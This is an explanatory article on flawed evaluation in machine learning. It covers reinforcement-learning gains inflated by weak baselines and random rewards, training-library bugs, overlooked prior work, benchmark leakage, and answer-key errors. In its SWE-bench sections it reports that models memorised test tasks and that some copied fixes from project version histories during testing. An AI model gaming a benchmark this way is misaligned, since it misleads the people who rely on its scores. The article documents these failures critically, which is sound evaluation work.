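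Open-RS's reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks almost entirely disappeared. Two other methods, STILL-3 and Light-R1, also brought no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gains held up, including on the 2025 exam.

Reinforcement learning clearly helped Alibaba's math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But LIMR's gain of 10 points on the 2024 AIME became a loss of about 1 point on the 2025 exam, and Oat-Zero's gain also vanished. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the methods adapted too closely to the older exam. The evidence for this is fairly good for LIMR and Oat-Zero. FastCuRL's gain only shrank from 7.6 to 4.7 points, and a change that small proves little when each year's exam has 30 questions.

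Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the math model scored 82.9% on MATH-500, more than any of the reinforcement learning versions. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning was the more dependable method. In one of their strongest examples, OpenThinker solved 30.5% of the 2024 AIME and 26.0% of the 2025 exam, while the Qwen model it started from solved 12.3% and 7.3%. But OpenThinker was trained on solutions written by a much larger reasoning model. The reinforcement learning methods for Qwen had no such teacher, so the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is better when both get the same help.

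### Starting scores that were too low

A paper can also exaggerate a gain by reporting too low a score for the starting model. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most gave the starting model a score well below the one in Qwen's official releases or in standardized tests. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when properly tested.

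*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most surprising of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before any further training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, the figures were 41.6% and 64.6%. Prabhu worked on both critical studies, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

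Chandak and colleagues pointed to several likely causes. Scoring programs may have missed correct answers that were not in the expected format. Researchers may have used an unsuitable temperature, cut off long solutions, or left out the worked examples that show a model what an answer should look like. If so, reinforcement learning can raise the score just by teaching the model to use the expected format. With the prompt that Shao and colleagues used, the scoring program could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers, which left plenty of room for such a gain.

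Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not re-score the trained models. Better scoring might have raised the trained models' scores too, making the gains larger than the corrected starting score suggests. The comparison therefore shows that the papers had not established how much their methods helped, but it does not show that the methods did nothing. Where a better prompt alone gives the untrained model the same score, however, that score can be explained without reinforcement learning.

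### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* attracted attention because its training seemed to work even when the rewards were meaningless. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a coin toss, so good and bad answers had the same chance of a reward and the changes should have canceled out on average. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, to 70.8%. It rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 24.1 with rewards for certain *wrong* answers.

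The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change the probability of a word. According to their analysis, clipping does not restrict likely and unlikely words equally, so training with random rewards tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers but only 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. When the researchers turned clipping off, the gain disappeared on average, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

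The low starting score makes these gains look much larger. From a starting score of 64.3%, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2, assuming that better scoring would not have changed the trained models' results.

The Spurious Rewards team addressed starting scores in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post that accompanied its full paper. The team had used Qwen's default prompt, which was a reasonable choice. With other prompts, the untrained model scored 55.8%, 61.6% and 63.2%. Its best score, 68.8%, came from Latin filler text unrelated to mathematics. The team argued that its findings were robust because training with several different prompts led to similar final scores. That supports the final scores, but it also means that the size of the gain depends mostly on the prompt used to score the untrained model. With the Latin text alone, the untrained model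 came within 2 points of the one trained on random rewards.

A revised version from February 2026, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted, still reports the 21.4-point gain, but Shao and colleagues now state in the abstract that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. They also recommend using random rewards as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, and testing whether a new reward beats them on more than one family of models. They now disagree little with Chandak and colleagues about what the training did, since both groups think it mostly brought out what the model could already do.

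It is less clear why random rewards work. They did little or nothing for most models outside the Qwen family, and even Qwen's gains nearly vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the models. Other researchers therefore suspect that Qwen had memorized older test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of the gains as an open question. It cites one study that found the clipping effect too small to matter and reported gains in other model families too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

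In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a more general rule, that meaningless rewards help only with tasks the model can already solve given several tries. They trained one Qwen and one Llama model on math problems and logic puzzles, with correct, random and other rewards. On one type of puzzle that suited Qwen, random rewards raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%. They checked whether the model had seen these puzzles before and found no sign of it, so memorization can't fully explain the gain. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, random rewards lowered Qwen's score from 45.2% to 32.7%.

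However, the same scoring problem seems to affect this study. Wu and colleagues reported a starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.6%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 57.5%, which is a gain of nearly 17 points by the study's own figures but 7 points below the starting model's score in the standardized test. The rule may still be right, but the math results are weak evidence for it.

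### Two bugs that weakened a standard baseline

In the cases so far, a low starting score made reinforcement learning look better than it was, but a low baseline can also hide how well reinforcement learning works. Reasoning models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. A series of papers proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two instead of running them one after the other, and many reported better math scores than the usual sequence. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the software that other teams had used to fine-tune their baselines.

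The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps researchers train large models with limited memory. It lowered the baseline as follows:

1. The model learns from a batch of examples at a time, in this case 64. If they don't all fit into the graphics processor's memory, the software splits them into smaller micro-batches.
2. For each micro-batch, the graphics processor calculates a gradient, which indicates how each of the model's weights should change. It adds up the gradients from all the micro-batches.
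3. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can leave the actual update of the weights to the computer's main processor. The software then has to copy the total gradient there first.
4. Because of a misplaced line of code, DeepSpeed copied the gradient only after the first micro-batch. The main processor never received the rest.

With eight micro-batches of eight examples, for instance, every update would use only eight of the 64 examples. The program gave no error message, and the model still learned, but less well. The bug had been in DeepSpeed since September 2024. The library's maintainers have now adopted the fix that Limozin and colleagues submitted.

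The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework that can use DeepSpeed. During fine-tuning, the software measures the model's error on each token of the example solutions and should average it over all tokens in the batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged each part of the batch separately and then averaged the results. If one part has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each counts for half, so a token in the short part has nine times the influence of one in the long part.

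Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, with three training runs each. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks and one test of general knowledge:

| Fine-tuned baseline (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Mean score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Only DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Other software, without these bugs | 53.8 |

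The last two rows match closely, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the main faults. The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline scores, because the mixed-policy methods had been trained with the other software. Some weak baselines had other causes. One team had fine-tuned its baseline with a tenth of the usual learning rate, and this unequal tuning lowered its score about as much as the two bugs together. Another team had copied its baseline scores from an affected paper.

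With these faults corrected, the usual recipe averaged 57.0 on six math benchmarks, 3.8 points more than the best of five mixed-policy methods. It also led when the reinforcement learning stage was cut from 500 steps to 50, and this short version needed less computation than either of the two rivals for which Limozin and colleagues made estimates. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, the recipe scored 43.7 and the best rival 21.5. On three tests outside mathematics, however, one mixed-policy method kept its lead over the usual recipe on the Qwen model, by 62.5 to 59.9.

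Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five rivals, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. For two of the five, they could not confirm how the original team had fine-tuned its baseline. This makes the 3.8-point lead less certain than the effect of the bugs, but the 22-point lead on Llama is too large for such details to explain easily. They note that mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already been properly fine-tuned. None of the papers had tried this, because they promoted their methods as a replacement for the separate stages.

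### What reinforcement learning still adds

Reinforcement learning worked in some of these same experiments, and none of the corrections shows that it fails in general. In the corrected comparison by Limozin and colleagues, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the math average from 52.2 to 57.0 on Qwen and from 33.9 to 43.7 on Llama. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that Open Reasoner Zero, a reinforcement learning model, beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model on five of six benchmarks.

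The logic puzzle results in *Mirage or Method?* are even harder to explain away. On one collection of puzzles, correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2% and rewards for the right format left it at 1.5%. If the model had only needed to learn how to present its answers, the format rewards should have helped too. The Llama model's score rose from 0.8% to 21.0% with correct rewards and did not improve with random or format rewards.

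A real gain can also fail to reach statistical significance. STILL-3 scored 34.7% on the 2024 AIME, 6 points more than its starting model, and Hochlehnert and colleagues rightly declined to count this as an improvement. But a 30-question test would often miss a true gain of that size, so the result does not show that STILL-3 had no effect.

All of these experiments were small by industry standards, with models of at most 8 billion parameters and often only a few hundred training steps. In the 2025 Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, argued that short training mainly brings out skills a model already has, while much longer training could teach new ones. He guessed that OpenAI had spent 1% to 3% of o1's total computation on training after the initial stage, and 10% to 30%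 for its successor o3. His main precedent was DeepMind's earlier use of reinforcement learning to produce Go and chess programs that play better than any human.

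## Records and discoveries that earlier work had already reached

A comparison can have well-tuned baselines, plenty of seeds and bug-free software, and still miss prior work that was as good or better.

If an overlooked paper had already reported the same result, the new method still works, but it isn't a discovery. If the earlier result was better, the claim to a record is also false. Often the earlier result holds only under slightly different conditions, and whether the new claim is still true then depends on its wording.

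### One function with two names

Each unit of a neural network passes the number it computes through a simple formula, the activation function. For years the usual choice was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. In October 2017, Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used an automated search to find better activation functions. The best one they found was x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They named it Swish and reported that replacing ReLU with it raised the ImageNet accuracy of two image classifiers by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points.

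Readers soon recognized the formula. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed it in 2016 as the sigmoid linear unit, or SiLU. Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had tested it early in 2017 in programs that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. The Google team revised its paper within weeks to credit Elfwing and colleagues. The revision also changed the formula to x · σ(βx), where β is adjustable and setting it to 1 gives the older function.

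The formula for Swish had appeared in earlier papers, but the tests on large image networks were new. The oversight mainly affected who got credit for the formula, since nothing in the earlier papers undermines the reported gains. The software library PyTorch now calls the function SiLU, while many language models use it in a component called SwiGLU, named after Swish.

### 48 multiplications or 46

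A claim is harder to judge when the earlier result looks better but has an extra condition. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by the standard method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, four for each of the 16 entries in the product. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be used twice on 4-by-4 matrices, first treating each matrix as four 2-by-2 blocks and then multiplying the blocks themselves, which takes only 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

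In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4x4 matrices with 48 multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, language models keep rewriting a program while an automatic scorer picks out the best versions. The company presented the method as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years. But Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications in 1970, as *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the forum MaplePrimes, pointed out. The blog post *Matrix multiplication update*, written when 49 was still the record for methods of Strassen's type, had already mentioned a "little-known method" by Shmuel Winograd that uses 48.

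Winograd's method works like this. Let a₁ and a₂ be neighbors in a row of the first matrix, and b₁ and b₂ the matching numbers in a column of the second. The product needs a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which normally takes two multiplications. Winograd used one:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

The last two terms are unwanted, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so the program computes each one once and subtracts it from every entry in that row or column. Each entry of a 4-by-4 product involves two such pairs, so the 16 entries take 32 multiplications. The rows take another 8 and the columns another 8, for a total of 48.

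Waksman found the unwanted terms with fewer multiplications by also computing (a₁ − b₂)(a₂ − b₁). Half the difference between the two products is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and half their sum is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. This is needed only for the seven entries in the first row and first column of the result, because the unwanted terms for the other nine follow by addition and subtraction. Each set of pairs then takes 7 × 2 + 9 = 23 multiplications, and the two sets take 46. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) later reached the same count without halving.

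All of these shortcuts require the numbers to commute, meaning that xy = yx. If you multiply out the left side of Winograd's equation and keep the factors in order, you get b₂a₂ where the product should have a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually differ for matrices, and when they differ, the method gives a wrong answer.

This matters because the savings are useful mainly for large matrices. A program can cut a large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, cut each block the same way, and continue down to single numbers. The blocks are matrices, so only a method that doesn't rely on multiplication commuting works at every level. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has five levels, because 4⁵ = 1,024. Strassen's method then takes 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48⁵, or about 255 million. Waksman's method can be used only at the last level, where the entries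 are single numbers, and using it there would lower AlphaEvolve's total to about 244 million.

Other researchers have since removed the new method's need for complex numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, 48 is still the lowest known number of multiplications for methods that work on blocks of real or complex numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

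| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Yes | None |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No | None |
| Strassen used twice, 1969 | 49 | Yes | None |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No | Halving must be possible |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Yes | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Halving and complex numbers |
| Version without complex numbers, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Halving must be possible |

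AlphaEvolve therefore set a record for methods that work on blocks, but not for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of numbers, which is the task many readers would have understood. The forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* quotes a note from DeepMind's paper that describes the method as being for "complex or real-valued matrices", and real and complex numbers both commute. Adding the word "noncommutative" to the announcement would have prevented most of the confusion.

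Fewer multiplications also don't automatically make a method faster, because it may need more additions. The MaplePrimes post reports 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's method before any optimization, while an optimized version of Strassen's needs 132. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes a version with 204 additions and similar operations. It uses one fewer multiplication than Strassen's but 72 more of these other operations, which makes it slower for single numbers. For blocks with m rows, however, a multiplication by the school method takes about 2m³ steps and an addition only m². If all steps take equally long, the new version is therefore faster once m is above about 36.

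### How little older work researchers cite

Waksman's paper was 55 years old when DeepMind announced its method, and machine learning researchers rarely cite anything nearly that old. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh et al., 2023) measured the age of works cited in language processing papers. About 62% had appeared in the five years before the citing paper, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited work rose from 1990 to 2014 and then fell. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) extended the analysis to about 240 million papers in 20 fields and found similar declines in many of them. The average age of cited work had fallen 12.8% from its peak in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning.

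These figures are only indirect evidence of missed work. Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as not citing enough relevant good work from the past, and they acknowledge that measuring this requires expert judgment of what is relevant and good. Language processing also changed its methods almost completely after 2014, so recent papers were often the most relevant. And age can't explain the Swish case, since the main test of the SiLU was only months old. More likely, the SiLU was missed because that test was in reinforcement learning, which researchers in image classification may not follow, and because a formula is hard to look up if you don't know what others have called it.

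### Ten "open" problems that were not open

Mathematicians also lose track of solutions. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are solved. Bloom marks a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it.

OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck praised GPT-5's literature search on October 12, 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, posting that the model had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, who led the company's science division, turned this into the claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

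Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers he hadn't known about (Fortune, 2025). Weil deleted the post. The Decoder notes that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim. There was no paper to retract, and the references GPT-5 had found were real and useful. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly by similar searches.

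The episode is weak evidence of what AI can do in mathematics now. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, OpenAI published comments from outside experts with the announcement. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have accepted if humans had written it alone. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked version is about 17 million lines long, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

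### New theorems that rest on uncredited work

A new theorem may still rely on earlier work that its authors don't credit. In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The committee withheld the proof while reviewing it and explained its findings in a statement on November 25. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* but found that the earlier work behind the construction was "not properly credited".

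A computer had already checked the logic, so the committee mainly had to decide whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A proof checker can't determine whether the ideas in a proof are new, so that part of the review still depended on people who knew the field. The theorem is still true, but the missing credit makes OpenAI's contribution look larger than it was.

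Sometimes even experts can't establish where an idea came from. OpenAI published a series of papers on the Penrose conjecture, which concerns the mass of space containing black holes. A group of mathematicians had been working on the same problem since before February 2026 and had circulated notes privately. In *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026), the group wrote that OpenAI's proof begins with modified versions of the group's equations, introduced with little motivation, "a bit like a magic trick". The group does not accuse OpenAI of copying, but says it does not know whether its notes influenced the result and has no way to find out under current practices. Two teams can arrive at the same equations independently, but OpenAI could not easily prove that it did so.

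### Novelty claims in AI-written research

Language models can also present old ideas as new when they write machine learning papers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. This is a harder test to pass than the one in earlier studies, which asked experts to rate how novel such ideas seemed. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without crediting the source. Automated plagiarism detectors were also poor at recognizing ideas deliberately copied with a language model.

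The 24% figure may be too low, since experts can only report the overlaps they find. It also doesn't measure how much worse AI is than people, because an equally determined search through human-written proposals would also find some borrowing.

The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for producing whole papers, checks the novelty of its ideas by searching a database of papers. When Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated it in 2025, they found that it relied on simple keyword searches and often mistook established techniques for new ones. One was the use of micro-batches in training, a standard technique built into libraries such as DeepSpeed. The system's papers cited a median of five works, few of them from 2020 or later. Artur Papoyan, a student in a course Beel taught at the University of Siegen, ran eight full research cycles in 2025 and also found well-known ideas labeled as original.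 Both evaluations tested a system that is primitive by late 2026 standards, so their error rates probably don't apply to current models.

Newer tests have begun to assess how well AI systems credit earlier work. In October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. About 30 referees scored attribution separately from correctness and exposition, without knowing which system had written each answer.

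No study seems to have measured whether AI reduces missed prior work overall. The effect probably depends largely on who checks the search. A mathematician could confirm the old solution that GPT-5 found to an Erdős problem by reading the paper. But if a system finds nothing and reports its own idea as new, there is no paper to read, and the search may have been poor. The number of results makes this problem worse, because experts have to look for predecessors of each one separately, and OpenAI alone released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026.

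## Leaked test data and benchmarks that change

A literature search can find an overlooked baseline, but it can't reveal a flaw in the benchmark itself. If models saw some of the test questions or answers in advance, the one that saw the most may get the top score, even when the results table is complete and every model in it is well tuned. Benchmarks also change after their release, so two scores reported a few months apart on the same benchmark may come from different versions of the test.

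### How the answers get out

In the crudest form of leakage, researchers test a model on the data it learned from. More often, an innocent-looking preparation step carries the information across. Suppose a political scientist wants to predict civil wars from a table with one row per country and year:

1. Many entries are missing. Countries at war, for example, may publish no poverty figures.
2. A program fills each gap with the average of the most similar rows. One of the columns it compares is the outcome, whether a war broke out.
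3. Rows with a war therefore borrow their poverty figures mostly from other rows with a war, and the filled-in figures start to differ between war and peace.
4. Only now does the researcher split the table into training and test data. The model learns which poverty figures go with war, and it does very well on the test rows, because the program used the answers to produce those figures.

Nobody knows the outcome of next year's conflicts, so the program can't fill the gaps this way for a real forecast, and the model's advantage disappears.

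Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of errors from sciences that had taken up machine learning. They found 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers, and every review reported leakage. They sorted the leaks into eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Researchers test the model on its own training data |
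| Joint preparation | They copy rare cases to balance the dataset and split it afterwards, so copies land on both sides |
| Joint choice of inputs | They use all the data, including the test part, to pick the most predictive variables |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both parts |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Data from the future | The model trains on later years and predicts earlier ones |
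| Related cases | Tissue samples from one patient are in both parts |
| Unrepresentative test data | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, often the hardest to diagnose |

The last row uses "leakage" more broadly than earlier writers did. When researchers drop the hard cases, no information reaches the model, but Kapoor and Narayanan include this practice because it also makes performance look better than it is.

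They describe the 294 papers as a lower bound, since fields use different names for these errors and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Neither number gives the share of all papers with leakage, although in many of the systematic reviews most of the papers had these errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analyzed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predict these wars far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil wars, used separate test data and shared their full code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed the complex models did better. All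 four had appeared in leading journals. One team had filled in missing values in its training and test data together, two had misused a dataset whose missing values were already filled in, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model rates a random case of war as riskier than a random case of peace. Political scientists had designed the logistic regressions to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction, so even the corrected comparison gave the complex models an advantage. Leakage can create a lead as well as inflate scores, because complex models can fit more intricate accidental patterns and so gain more from it than simple ones do.

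### Models that have read the test

Language models learn from so much web text that their developers can easily include a public benchmark in the training data without noticing. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI selected the tasks from an older benchmark in 2024, with three engineers checking each candidate. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements.

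OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of contamination, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. All three (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) had been trained on at least some of the tasks. Given only the identification number of one task, Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix.

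The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not reliably solve, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws. In over a third of the 138, the hidden tests required details that were not in the task description. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 19%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

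Together, the two faults made the top scores hard to interpret. If about 82 tasks were flawed (59.4% of 138), a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the record was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

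A higher score could therefore mean that a model remembered more. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but does not say how many points this added. The questioning was designed to extract memories by any available means, so it proves that models had seen particular tasks but does not measure how much this helped them.

### Four sources of drift

Models' exposure to a benchmark grows over time even if nobody changes it. The training data for a 2026 model is more likely to include material about a 2023 test than the data for a 2023 model, so the same questions are easier for the newer model. The other three sources of benchmark drift are changes to the questions, the answer key and the scoring software.

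The research group Epoch AI keeps a log of such changes for FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the group corrected a misstated problem in January 2026 and re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on that tier, two of which solved the corrected version. In the same update, it fixed a fault in the grading program, regraded old answers, and credited five model versions with a solution. Two months earlier, it had raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because models kept reaching it. It re-ran only a selection of recent models, so some older scores still reflect the lower limit.

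Answer keys can be wrong for years before anyone corrects them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) re-examined questions from MMLU, a test for language models. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the key, and published a corrected set.

Teams can use different scoring software even when the benchmark itself has not changed. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that marks "$4.00" wrong because the listed answer is "4". The Decoder reported on tests in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives the model its tools could move a score by up to 11 points.

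### Errors that hid progress

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 12 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems and corrected another 12.

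When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, so the best models lose the most points. In the old Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, so a perfect model would have scored 62% if it got no credit for any of them. GPT-5.5's reported score rose from 35% to 73% after the update.

The corrections explain most of this rise, but probably not all of it. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 35% was about 17 of 48 problems and 73% is about 30 of 41. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would raise its score from 17 of 48 to 17 of 41, or 41%. If it then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would reach 29 of 41, or 71%. At least one more solution must have come from something else, such as a luckier run or different settings. There were probably more, since the model is unlikely to have gone from solving none of the 12 corrected problems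 to solving all of them when they are this hard.

The models' ranking stayed similar because every model usually loses the same point on a faulty problem. If two models would score 80% and 60% on a sound test, but 38% of the problems count as wrong whatever they answer, they would score about 50% and 37%. The better model still leads, by 12 points instead of 20. Such errors rarely produce a false state-of-the-art claim, but they can make the whole field look less capable than it is.

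By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) on the revised tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). No model could have achieved this score on the old version. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so exposure is harder to rule out for its models than for others. But exposure can't explain points that a model gained from corrections to the answer key.

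### SWE-bench Pro and the timing of its audit

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

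An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view, so the two counts aren't fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and some of those may be broken too.

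Some tests were too strict, some instructions left out requirements, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behavior, all of which make good solutions fail. Other tests were too weak, so incomplete repairs could pass. The scores can therefore be wrong in both directions, and arithmetic suggests that they were. A model with 80.3% fails only 144 tasks. If 200 to 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 to 105 of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or knowledge it shouldn't have had. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the projects' version histories, which is leakage during the test instead of before it.

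The audit drew immediate criticism because Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Critics accused OpenAI of treating the benchmark as authoritative while it was ahead and blaming the test once it fell behind. Sina's Chinese news item *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), whose headline begins "Double standards?!", collected these reactions.

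The timing doesn't affect whether the tasks are broken. The 731 tasks are public, so xAI or anyone else can check whether a test requires something that the instructions leave out. Artificial Analysis also dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did. Still, a company that audits a benchmark only after losing on it will find real errors but give a biased picture, because it never examines the benchmarks that favor it as closely. OpenAI's post also doesn't compare the two models on the sound tasks alone, which would have shown whether Grok 4.5's lead depended on the broken ones.

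Auditors with no competing model could help, and audits are starting to require less work. Researchers at Stanford look for questions that unusually many models get wrong, have a language model explain what might be wrong with them, and pass the results to people for review. In nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged had flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use AI agents to search individual tasks for unstated requirements and grading faults that human annotators tend to miss.

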